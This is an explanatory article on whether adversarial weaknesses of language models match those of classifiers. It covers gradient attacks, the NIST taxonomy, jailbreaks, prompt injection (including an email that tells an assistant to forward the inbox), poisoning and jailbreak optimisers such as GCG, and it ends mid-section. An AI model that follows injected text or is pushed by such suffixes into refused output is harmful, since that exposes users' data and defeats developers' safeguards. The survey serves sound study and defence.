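# Are adversarial vulnerabilities in language models the same as those in machine-learning classifiers?

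## What is an adversarial attack on a classifier, and how does a language model differ from one?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make a machine-learning model fail, and how developers can prevent it. The field first focused on classifiers, which assign an input to one of a fixed set of labels, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. In the 2020s much of the field turned to language models, which write text piece by piece and now run inside search engines, office software and programming tools. Both kinds of model are trained statistically on large amounts of data, so they may share weaknesses. But attacks on them might fall into the same classes without having the same causes, and even if the causes were the same, a defence built for one kind of model might not work on the other.

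### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns a probability for each label. If the input is an image, $x$ is a list of numbers, one for each pixel in each colour channel. Each colour photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard test set, is 32 by 32 pixels, so $x$ contains 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower a loss $L(f(x), y)$, which is small when $f$ gives the correct label $y$ a high probability and large when it does not.

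An attacker uses the same loss in the opposite direction. The weights stay fixed, and the attacker looks for a change $d$ to the input that makes the loss as large as possible:

$$\max_{d}\; L(f(x+d),\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|d\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\|d\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single number in the list, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. A common budget for colour images is 8/255, which means the attacker may change each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, by at most 8. If the model gives a wrong answer on $x+d$, then $x+d$ is an adversarial example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with two pictures of a panda that look identical to a person, but the network labels only one of them correctly.

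Without a budget limiting changes to the image, the problem would be trivial, because an attacker could replace the panda with a dog and the classifier would be right to label it a dog. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than half its range can turn the whole image a uniform grey, which defeats any classifier. The budget only roughly captures whether two images look the same to a person, but it gives researchers a common problem to work on.

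### Two ways to find the worst change

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the cheapest widely used attack, the fast gradient sign method:

$$d = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ contains one number per pixel value, which is positive if raising that value slightly would raise the loss and negative if it would lower the loss. The method uses only the signs of these numbers, moving every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. It needs a single gradient computation. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 and drove the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9%. A deeper network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. This budget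 is large, but the digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them.

One big step is the best choice only if the loss changes at a steady rate all the way to the edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent drops that assumption. It takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and returns the input to the allowed region whenever a step has left it:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^t), y))\big)$$

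The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi$ brings the input back within the budget, which for this kind of limit means clipping. Mądry and colleagues used steps of size 2 with a budget of 8 on CIFAR-10. Without clipping, seven steps could move a pixel value 14 units from where it started, which would exceed the budget.

They also measured how much the extra search lowers accuracy. Their test network, trained on adversarial examples to make it more robust, classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Accuracy fell to 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, to 50.0% under seven steps of projected gradient descent and to 45.8% under twenty. All three attacks used the same network and perturbation budget and differed only in effort. Accuracy under any particular attack is therefore an upper bound on a model's robustness, and a weak attack can make the model look more robust than it is. These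 results date from 2017, but Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, still describe robustness to small bounded perturbations as a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved.

### Why tiny changes add up

Even a linear model shows where the attacker's advantage comes from. In this example, the score is $s(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$ over 3,072 pixel values, and every weight $w_i$ is either +0.01 or −0.01. Changing the input by $d$ shifts the score by $\sum_i w_i d_i$.

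In the worst case, the attacker gives each change the same sign as its weight. Every pixel value then adds 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.00031, to the score, and all 3,072 values together raise it by about 0.96.

If a coin toss instead decides whether each pixel value goes up or down by 8/255, each change is as large as before, but about half of them cancel the other half. The expected shift is zero, and the typical shift (the standard deviation) is 0.00031 × √3,072, or about 0.017. Suppose the model treats the score as log-odds and initially gives the correct label a 62% probability. Random noise typically moves that probability by less than half a percentage point, while the worst-case change lowers it to 38%, which flips the label.

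The gap between the two cases grows with the number of inputs. The sum of aligned contributions grows in proportion to $n$, the number of pixel values. When the contributions are random and independent, the variance of their sum grows in proportion to $n$, so its typical size grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. The ratio is $n/\sqrt{n} = \sqrt{n}$, which is about 55 here and about 388 for a color image of 224 by 224 pixels. This ratio doesn't depend on the budget or the size of the weights. Testing a model with random noise therefore gives almost no information about what an attacker could do to it.

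Real networks show the same pattern. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits whose pixel values ran from 0 to 1. The digits became hardly readable, but the model still classified 51% of them correctly. Crafted changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Researchers disagree about whether deep networks fail for the same reason as the linear score. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they do, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that adversarial changes cross many of a network's linear pieces, which contradicts the assumption behind that argument.

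### Where the field began, and its four families of attack

The early work on adversarial examples was about text, although images later made them famous. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, studied spammers who added "non-spam" words to their emails and broke up suspicious words with punctuation. They modelled spam filtering as a game in which each change to a message has a cost. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that gets the message through, and gives up if that cost exceeds the gain. The limit on changes is economic rather than visual, because the edited advertisement still has to sell something. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, complain that later researchers often date the field from 2014 and rediscover findings already in the spam literature.

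Two groups independently found the gradient methods in 2013. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a deep network produce a label of their choice. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. They followed the gradient up to a maximum distance and projected back to that limit when they overshot it. Their attacker kept going after the file passed as harmless, because the defender could otherwise catch it by shifting the detection threshold slightly. The PDF format also limited the attack, since an attacker can add content to a file but cannot feasibly remove it.

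All of these attacks depend on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send queries and look at the answers. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the attacker had complete knowledge of the filter. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called this unrealistic and instead studied how an attacker could reverse-engineer a classifier. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. A black-box attacker can also train a substitute model, attack that with full access, and hope that the result transfers to the target. Even black-box attackers know something about the target.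 As Biggio and Roli observe, anyone attacking an animal classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and that its training data were pictures of animals.

Changing the input is only one way to attack a model, and researchers usually distinguish four families:

- **Evasion** alters the input at the time of use and leaves the model itself unchanged; adversarial examples belong here.
- **Poisoning** corrupts the model through its training data, as when Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that control of 1% of the training messages was enough to make the SpamBayes spam filter useless.
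- **Privacy attacks** recover information about the training data, for instance whether a particular person's medical record was in it (membership inference).
- **Model extraction** recovers the model's parameters or copies its behaviour by querying it; Vassilev and colleagues file it under privacy, but the secret at stake is the developer's rather than that of the people in the data.

### A language model is a classifier that runs in a loop

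A language model reads and writes tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, $t_1, \dots, t_k$, it computes a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities with a function called the softmax:

$$p(v \mid t_1,\dots,t_k) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Many image classifiers also end in this formula. A language model is formally a classifier whose input is the text so far and whose labels are the tokens in its vocabulary. The system then picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer input. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of the tokens picked at each step.

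A CIFAR-10 classifier chooses among ten labels, but a language model picks tokens in a loop, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens it has $10^{500}$ possible replies of 100 tokens. For most requests, none of these is the one correct $y$ that the attacker's loss function needs, so someone has to decide which replies count as a successful attack. Rando and colleagues note that "harmful" has no formal definition, and that researchers have often resorted to using a second language model as the judge, which makes mistakes and which an attacker can sometimes fool as well.

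Attacks on language models also usually have no budget limiting how much the attacker can change the input. An attacker altering an image has to stay close to the original because the original determines the correct label. But if a developer never wants a language model to give instructions for making a weapon, any input that produces them is a successful attack, whatever its length or style. Rando and colleagues say that researchers almost always leave the attacker's search space unbounded for this reason. Some even let the attacker retrain the model. This would be pointless against an image classifier, since anyone who can retrain it can simply make it inaccurate, but it is a serious threat to a language model because an attacker seeking forbidden information does not need to preserve the rest of the model's behaviour.

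Training also gives a language model behaviour that a classifier lacks. In the usual sequence, as Vassilev and colleagues describe it, developers first train the model to predict the next token on huge quantities of internet text, then train it on a smaller set of good replies. Finally, they collect human judgements about which of several replies is better, fit a reward model to those judgements, and use reinforcement learning to make highly rated replies more likely. In the later stages, the model learns to follow instructions and to refuse requests that the developer has ruled out. It generates a refusal token by token, like any other reply, and has no separate "refuse" label among its outputs.

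A language model's input can also come from several writers. An image classifier receives one image, whereas a language model's context, meaning all the text it processes at a given step, may hold the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, earlier turns of the conversation, and retrieved documents and web pages. The application joins all of this into one sequence of tokens, and the model has no separate channels for instructions and data. Some applications also connect the model to tools. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, list files, email, calendars, databases, terminals and robots among the things a model may now operate. A bad output can then be an action, and its result enters the context and influences the next step.

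### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

People often confuse jailbreaks and prompt injections, two attacks on language models that have no settled equivalent in the older literature. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is text that the model follows as an instruction even though the attacker who wrote it had no authority to give one. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in a document, a web page or the result of a tool call rather than from the user.

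In practice, jailbreaks and indirect injections differ in who attacks whom. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and gets the model to break the developer's rule. In an indirect injection, the attacker is a third party who may never touch the application, and the user is often the victim. Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email, and one message contains text telling the assistant to forward the rest of the inbox to a stranger. Forwarding email is an ordinary task that the assistant is supposed to perform, and the request is a problem only because it comes from the attacker rather than the user. Training the assistant to refuse dangerous requests would therefore not obviously help.

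Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang treat jailbreaking as a possible subclass or goal of prompt injection, since an attacker can also plant text in a web page to elicit forbidden output, but they count data theft, misuse of tools and the leaking of hidden prompts as injection too. The consequences of an attack depend as much on what the model is connected to as on the model itself. A successful attack on a chatbot without tools produces text that the developer did not want, while the same attack on an agent with access to a database can delete records.

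## Why would the vulnerabilities be the same?

A jailbreak written in plain English looks nothing like a panda photograph with slightly altered pixels. Many researchers nevertheless expect language models and classifiers to share weaknesses, because developers build both by fitting a statistical model to data. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers fit both kinds of model to data by minimising a prediction error.
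2. A model fitted in this way is reliable only where the data constrain it.
3. An attacker can search for inputs outside that region.
4. Therefore both kinds of model share the same classes of vulnerability.

### What the premises assume

The first premise is literally true of pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) describes the training text as pairs $(y, z)$, where $y$ is the context and $z$ is the word that fits it. Training minimises the sum of the losses $\ell(f_\theta(y), z)$ over all pairs, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The same formula describes the training of an image classifier if $y$ is a photograph and $z$ is a label such as "panda". *Do Large Language Models (Really) Need Statistical Foundations?* (Su, 2025) also calls language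 models "inherently statistical models", but adds that their outputs are random, whereas a classifier's output usually has one fixed correct value.

Later training fits the premise less well, because reinforcement learning has no correct next token to predict. Prediction error still matters indirectly, since developers train the reward model to predict which replies people prefer.

*Bleeding Pathways* (2025) gives a simple reason to believe the second and third premises. It points out that the image classifier AlexNet has $256^{224\times224\times3}$ possible inputs, or about $10^{362{,}500}$, so nobody can work out the correct answer to each one. The number of possible prompts also grows exponentially with their length.

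But a large input space does not by itself make a system vulnerable. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has $2^{128}$ possible inputs, and it gets them all right because its rule is correct everywhere. The size of the input space explains why developers cannot find every error by testing, but not why the errors exist or why attackers can find them with little effort.

It is also unclear what "outside that region" means. An adversarial image is very close to an ordinary photograph, so it is outside the region only in the sense that it has been changed in a direction along which training images rarely vary. The email injection from the previous section is harder to place outside the region, because forwarding email is an ordinary task and the attacker may not need to leave the well-covered region.

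Even if all three premises hold, they cover only evasion. Poisoning also requires that an attacker can write some of the training data, and membership inference usually requires that the model has a lower loss on its training examples than on comparable new ones.

### Who makes the argument, and how strongly

Vassilev and colleagues make the most general version of the claim. They define adversarial machine learning as the study of attacks that exploit the "statistical, data-based nature" of machine-learning systems. This definition mainly separates attacks on what a model learned from attacks on the servers that run it, which belong to ordinary cybersecurity. Two attacks that fit the definition can still work in different ways.

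The software-security specialist Gary McGraw treats language models as a special case of machine learning. In *Interview with Gary McGraw* (2024), McGraw and Farrow discuss how the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning narrowed its risk analysis of generic machine learning to language models. In the summary of a talk, McGraw counts 78 risks for generic machine learning and 81 for language models, but these totals do not show how many risks appear on both lists. Unlike spam filters, language models produce text that ends up on the internet, and the first of their top ten risks is that mistakes in this text enter the training data of later models.

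The argument also has a popular form. Marcus (2025), in *New Ways to Corrupt LLMs*, calls language models "statistical-correlation machines".

In *Adversarial Evasion on LLMs*, Guerraoui and Pinot (2024) review attacks on image classifiers and suggest, more cautiously, that the lessons could "presumably" help attackers design new jailbreaks. At the time, however, people wrote most jailbreaks by hand, and most text-based evasion attacks did not work on chatbots. The most impressive attacks targeted models that accept images as well as text, because the attacker could alter the pixels. The classifier methods therefore worked best on images, the same kind of input that image classifiers take. By March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues had listed optimisation-based attacks as one of three broad groups of techniques for attacking a language model through its prompt.

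El-Mhamdi and colleagues make the strongest claim, although it concerns poisoning and privacy rather than evasion. They argue that no one can make a large model both highly accurate and secure, because training one securely is unlikely to be easier than the simpler problem of estimating an average when some of the people supplying the data are malicious. Training repeatedly averages gradients computed from many people's data, so a robust training method needs an average that a malicious minority cannot distort. Known lower bounds on the error of such an average increase with the number of weights and with how much honest people's data vary.

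Part of the difficulty is that honest contributions already differ widely. Suppose a user supplies $m$ examples to a model with $d$ weights, and each component of the gradient varies between examples with standard deviation $\sigma$. The user's average gradient will typically be about $\sigma\sqrt{d/m}$ away from the true average. With 1,000 examples and a million weights, this distance is about $32\sigma$. With a billion weights it is $1{,}000\sigma$, so a malicious contributor can submit a gradient much further from the true average without standing out.

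El-Mhamdi and colleagues say that image generators and recommendation systems have these problems too. But they contrast all of these with standard image classification, where people usually give the same image the same label. People disagree much more about how to complete a sentence naming the greatest tennis player of all time. So the same mathematics applies to both kinds of model, but it implies that poisoning will be harder to prevent in a language model.

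Not everyone accepts the comparison between jailbreaks and adversarial examples. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) distinguishes attacks on classifiers, which make the model choose a wrong output, from jailbreaks, which release unsafe outputs. A model that gives accurate instructions for making a weapon has made no factual error. Someone who accepts the comparison could reply that the model should have refused, so its output was still wrong.

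### Three meanings of "the same"

Part of this disagreement is about what "the same" means. Two vulnerabilities could belong to the same class, have the same cause, or have the same remedy, and each claim needs different evidence.

Attacks belong to the same class if the attacker has a similar goal and similar access, and acts at the same stage of the model's life. The best evidence that language models and classifiers share a class of attack is a definition that fits both without changes, such as "working out whether a given item was in the training data". An attack on language models with no counterpart among classifiers would count against the claim that their vulnerabilities are the same in this sense. This kind of sameness is the easiest to establish, but it can become trivial when the definition is too broad. For example, "giving the model a harmful input" covers both a modified image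 of a panda and a malicious email without explaining either.

A shared cause is harder to show, because different mechanisms can produce similar failures. The most useful experiments would change the suspected cause and test whether attacks still work. For example, researchers could remove a certain kind of feature from the training data of both classifiers and language models. If both became harder to fool, that would be good evidence of a shared cause, but if attacks on one kind of model continued to work, that would be evidence against it.

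To test whether language models and classifiers share a remedy, we can take a defence developed for one and see whether it also protects the other, including against an attacker who knows about the defence and adapts to it. If it protects only one of them, that defence is not a shared remedy. If it protects neither, we learn little, because it could have failed for a different reason in each.

None of these claims implies the others. Limiting the number of queries can slow down many black-box attacks on any model, whatever makes the model vulnerable. Two models could also be vulnerable for the same reason but need different defences. Rando and colleagues explain that researchers could design classifier defences with mathematical guarantees because the problem had explicit properties, such as a perturbation budget. Attackers on language models usually face no such budget, so the guarantees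 would not apply directly to those models even if the weakness were the same.

### What NIST's taxonomy counts as shared

Vassilev and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison of attack classes. Their taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has one tree for predictive AI, which mainly means classifiers, and another for generative AI, which includes language models. Each attack has an identifier, and some identifiers appear in both trees. The table gives the last three digits of each identifier.

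| Place in the index | Attacks | Top-level headings |
|---|---|---|
| Both trees | Data poisoning (013), backdoor poisoning (023), targeted poisoning (024), model poisoning through the supply chain (051), membership inference (033) | Availability, integrity, privacy, supply chain |
| Predictive AI only | Evasion (022), black-box evasion (025), poisoning and backdoors without control of the labels (012, 021), other model poisoning (011, 026), attacks that waste energy or time (014), model extraction (031), data reconstruction (032), property inference (034) | None |
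| Generative AI only | Prompt injection (018), indirect prompt injection (015), misaligned outputs (027), prompt extraction (035), leaks from user interactions (036), training data attacks (037), data extraction (038), compromising connected resources (039) | Misuse |

Only five of the 23 identifiers appear in both trees, four of them forms of poisoning, but this count understates the overlap. Vassilev and colleagues say model extraction also applies to generative AI, although the generative index omits it. The index also omits evasion, but they describe optimised prompts as similar to white-box evasion attacks on classifiers. Their diagram of generative attacks includes some that increase computation, which resemble the energy and time attacks on classifiers. Counting these three as shared would raise the overlap from five to eight.

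Some attacks on language models have no obvious counterpart in classifiers. Prompt extraction steals the developer's standing instructions, which a classifier usually does not have. An attack that compromises connected resources needs a model with access to something like a database or an inbox. The generative tree also includes the goal of misuse, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the system, for example with a jailbreak. A classifier can serve a harmful purpose, but its fixed labels do not normally include information that the developer has trained it to withhold.

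Even a shared identifier is evidence only that two attacks belong to the same class. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, but not by the mechanism that makes the attacks work. A backdoor in an image classifier and one in a chatbot can therefore have the same identifier even if the two models store it differently.

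They report that defences against poisoning "largely overlap" between predictive and generative AI. For example, a dataset's publisher can release cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of the files, so that anyone who downloads the data can check that nobody has replaced the files. This works for both photographs and web pages because the check happens before training. The two kinds of AI can therefore share a remedy for one route to poisoning, but this is not evidence that the models share an internal weakness.

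### Old problems in a harder form

In *Emerging Security Challenges of Large Language Models* (2024), Debar, Laskov and colleagues, a working group at the German computer-science centre Dagstuhl, examined how language models differ from traditional machine learning, using ChatGPT as their example. Most of the differences they found concern how developers build and supply the models. Pre-training is so expensive that few organisations can afford it, so the developers of many applications fine-tune someone else's model, sometimes repeatedly. Each stage adds data that an attacker might influence, including human ratings and users' conversations.

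Poisoned text will probably be a small fraction of a language model's training data, so Debar and colleagues think it would be difficult to damage the whole model. They think attacks on particular topics remain feasible, because attackers can see much of the public data and plan their poison around it, especially for topics it covers sparsely. They also note that a feature of a user's message, such as its sentiment or an unusual phrase, could trigger a backdoor without the user intending it.

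These differences affect how easily an attacker can reach the model and what the attacker can achieve. They are compatible with a shared statistical cause. But Debar and colleagues also say that researchers need to reassess what existing adversarial attacks mean for language models. They describe a traditional adversarial attack as a subtle change that would not alter a human's response. Many jailbreaks are not subtle, so they would not meet this definition.

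Rando and colleagues agree that the field is studying many of the same topics, but argue that language models have made the problems less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. They check six research areas for seven difficulties, such as defining a successful attack or reproducing a result. They find six of the seven in research on jailbreaks, all seven in research on poisoning and backdoors, and three in research on membership inference. NIST lists poisoning and membership inference in both trees, so problems with the same name can still differ a great deal. For instance, the developer of a small classifier can often retrain it without one example and compare the two versions, but this is usually too expensive for a large language model.

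Rando and colleagues also discuss four views that differ from their own:

- **The field has moved from toy problems to real ones.** Researchers could define simple bounded problems for language models too, for instance by limiting an attacker to a prefix of fixed length, but have mostly chosen not to. On this view, the problems look harder partly because researchers chose harder ones.
- **Jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than adversarial examples.** An image classifier must recognise guacamole in the right pictures without ever mistaking a cat for guacamole, whereas a language model simply has to avoid certain outputs in every context. Rando and colleagues reply that a user can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, which makes "never produce this" difficult to define or test.
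- **Layers of safeguards may reduce the risk enough.** They accept that such systems protect users, but worry that complicated and secret defences prevent outsiders from testing them properly.
- **Newer models are already harder to attack.** They think this may be true of typical attacks, but as of February 2025 they saw little progress against the worst ones.

The first view matters most for the comparison. If researchers imposed a strict budget on attacks against language models, some of the apparent difference from classifiers might disappear, but the budget would also exclude many attacks that people use in practice. If the second view is correct, developers of language models have a defence that doesn't work for image classifiers, because an image classifier has no label that it should avoid in every context.

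### Does a shared origin imply a shared cause?

The original argument's conclusion does not follow from its premises if "the same" means "the same cause". Fitting a model to data is a very general procedure that does not determine which attacks will work. In the previous section's linear model with $n$ inputs, a crafted change had a $\sqrt{n}$ advantage in size over random noise. A model with a single input is also a statistical model fitted to data, but its $\sqrt{n}$ is 1, so a crafted change has no such advantage.

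Vassilev and colleagues compare language models' lack of separate channels for data and instructions to the flaw behind SQL injection, which affects ordinary database software. If that comparison is right, something like prompt injection doesn't need a statistical origin, and a statistical origin isn't enough to make evasion possible.

A weakness can also come from statistical learning and still be absent from classifiers. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak robustness, attributes language models' susceptibility to their learned tendency to cooperate with requests and their tendency to continue the text already there. A classifier that only assigns a label has no reply to continue. If this explanation is correct, jailbreaks and adversarial images exploit different things that models learn from data. Other proposed mechanisms are also specific to language models, including an account of prompting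 as Bayesian inference, in which the context changes the model's estimate of what kind of text it is continuing.

A shared cause is also hard to establish because researchers have not agreed on the cause for classifiers. Rando and colleagues say the field has struggled to fully understand why even simple models are vulnerable. Until that is clearer, it is safer to say only that both kinds of model have properties that could make them vulnerable, such as very large input spaces. Researchers still need to test each proposed mechanism in both.

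The connection is more precise for ordinary mistakes. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) notes that any language model can either predict the next token or generate text, although the two tasks have different requirements. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that errors in generated text are related to errors in classification.

They divide all plausible strings into a set of valid ones, $\mathcal{V}$, and a set of errors, $\mathcal{E}$. They then define a classification problem called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test strings come from the training distribution, which they assume contains no errors, and half are random members of $\mathcal{E}$. To use a language model as the classifier, they label a string valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The result is:

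$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the probability that the model generates an error, and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the fraction of Is-It-Valid questions it gets wrong. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability that the model and the training distribution each give to the strings above the threshold. Kalai and colleagues argue that $\delta$ is small after pre-training.

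For example, suppose a model knows nothing about someone's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability. There is one valid date and 364 errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date has a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold, and the classifier labels them all as errors. Since it is wrong only about the true date, which makes up half of the test, $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is 1/2. No string is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. By the formula, the model must generate a wrong date at least $1 - 1/364$, or about 99.7%, of the time. Guessing uniformly does give a wrong date 364 times out of 365, which is also about 99.7%.

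Kalai and colleagues conclude that the statistical factors that cause misclassification also cause errors in language models. This shared cause does not depend on next-token prediction or on a particular neural-network design. But the proof does not involve an attacker. Both error rates are averages, one over strings that the model generates and the other over a fixed test distribution, whereas an attacker looks for the worst input. A model can do well on average and still fail badly on inputs chosen to make it fail, as the experiments with random and crafted noise on handwritten digits showed. The proof also assumes error-free training data, which excludes poisoning. For hallucinations, the errors in $\mathcal{E}$ are plausible falsehoods, so they do not include accurate instructions for making a weapon.

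## Do the optimisation methods that fool image classifiers work on language models?

Gradient methods find inputs that fool an image classifier quickly and with little compute. They also work well on language models that accept images, but are slower and less reliable when the input is text. Researchers have greatly improved the text versions since 2023, but attacks written by hand have often worked better, which did not happen with image classifiers.

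### Why text is harder to search

Projected gradient descent depends on small steps. An attacker can raise a pixel value from 100 to 101, recompute the gradient and repeat. In text, the attacker can't move 1% of the way from "cat" to "dog" and has to replace one whole token with another.

Suppose an attacker can add a 20-token suffix to a request, and the model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. There are $32{,}000^{20}$ possible suffixes, or about $10^{90}$. Even if the attacker changes only one token at a time, there are 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 possible substitutions at each step, and testing them all would take 640,000 runs of the model.

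But the size of the search space isn't the main problem. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, compare an image of 224 by 224 pixels with 32 tokens of text, which take up the same amount of room in one of the models they attacked. The text has $10^{128}$ possible values, assuming a dictionary of 10,000 words, and the image has vastly more. The image is still easier to attack, because one gradient shows how to change all the pixels at once, and the gradient stays fairly accurate over a small step. More inputs can even help the attacker, as the $\sqrt{n}$ advantage in the linear model showed.

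An attacker can also compute gradients for text. We can write each token as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the entry for that token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The gradient estimates how the loss would change if one of these entries rose slightly. However, replacing a token changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, whereas an image attack with a budget of 8/255 changes each pixel value by at most about 3% of its range. The gradient is a straight-line estimate, which is usually less accurate for larger changes, so it is much more likely to be wrong about a token substitution than about a pixel change.

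### From text classifiers to GPT-2

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used this rough estimate anyway. Their main target was a classifier that read news stories character by character and sorted them into four topics. If $J$ is the loss, the estimated effect of replacing character $a$ with character $b$ at a given position is:

$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

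The attacker runs the classifier once and computes the gradient once to estimate the effect of every possible substitution at every position. A search then combines several promising changes. When allowed to change up to 10% of the characters, the attack made the classifier give a wrong label with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of the stories. People's median accuracy fell only from 87.5% on the original stories to 85.7% on the altered ones.

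Substituting whole words was harder. Changing "good" to "bad" in a film review changes the correct label as well as the classifier's answer, so Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only substitutions that were likely to preserve the meaning. Under those rules, one or two substitutions fooled a sentiment classifier on just 41 reviews, 2% of those it had originally classified correctly. Part of the difficulty of attacking text therefore came from the limits on allowed changes, and an attacker who doesn't need to preserve a meaning has much more freedom.

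Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, took advantage of that freedom by adding words to the text instead of replacing them. They looked for a short sequence, called a trigger, that would work on any input. A model converts each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and they chose replacements for a trigger token with embedding $e$ by solving:

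$$\min_{e'}\; (e' - e)^{\top}\, \nabla_{e} L$$

Here $L$ is the loss for the label the attacker wants, averaged over a batch of inputs, and $e'$ ranges over the embeddings of real tokens. This is the HotFlip estimate with embeddings in place of one-hot vectors. A three-word trigger reduced a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, adding a single word reduced accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on the pairs where it does.

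They then attacked GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They used the same search algorithm and changed only the loss function, so that it rewarded triggers that made a set of racist sentences more likely. The resulting trigger caused GPT-2 to write racist text even after harmless user input. A method for attacking classifiers therefore worked almost unchanged on a language model. But OpenAI had not trained GPT-2 to refuse anything, so the trigger did not have to overcome refusal training.

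### Attacks that exist but that the optimisers miss

By 2023, developers were training chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and existing text attacks mostly failed on these chatbots. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) used two optimisers to choose up to 30 tokens of a conversation to try to make a model produce toxic words. When these tokens came after the user's question, the stronger optimiser, ARCA, succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2 and 61% on LLaMA, a model without safety training. It succeeded only 8% of the time on Vicuna, a version of LLaMA with some safety training.

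The safety training might have made Vicuna robust, or the optimisers might have been too weak to find attacks that existed. To distinguish these explanations, Carlini and colleagues tested the optimisers on problems known to have a solution. For example, GPT-2 almost always follows "Barack" with "Obama", but some unusual earlier text makes it produce a closing bracket instead. They tried huge numbers of short token sequences by brute force to find ones that produced a rare continuation. Then they checked whether each optimiser could find any sequence of the same length that produced the same continuation.

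ARCA solved 11.1% of these tests and the other optimiser, GBDA, 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens to control, ARCA solved only 30.6% and GBDA 9.5%. A failed search was therefore very weak evidence that a model was safe. Weak attacks had also been misleading about image classifiers, but on these tests even the best attacks available at the time missed about nine in ten known solutions. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text optimiser could break models with safety training.

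### Greedy coordinate gradient

A better optimiser appeared the following month. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG. The attacker leaves the harmful request $q$ as it is and adds a suffix $s$, which the algorithm chooses to minimise:

$$L(s) = -\log p(y^\star \mid q, s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(y^\star_i \mid q, s, y^\star_1, \dots, y^\star_{i-1})$$

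The target $y^\star$ is a short opening of $H$ tokens in which the model agrees to the request and repeats it. Although there is no single correct output, the attacker doesn't have to specify the whole harmful reply, because a model that has begun by agreeing tends to continue. The opening repeats the request because a suffix that only had to produce agreement could change the subject. How the model's internal workings allow a suffix to overcome a refusal is covered in the next section.

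Each step of GCG combines the gradient with trial and error:

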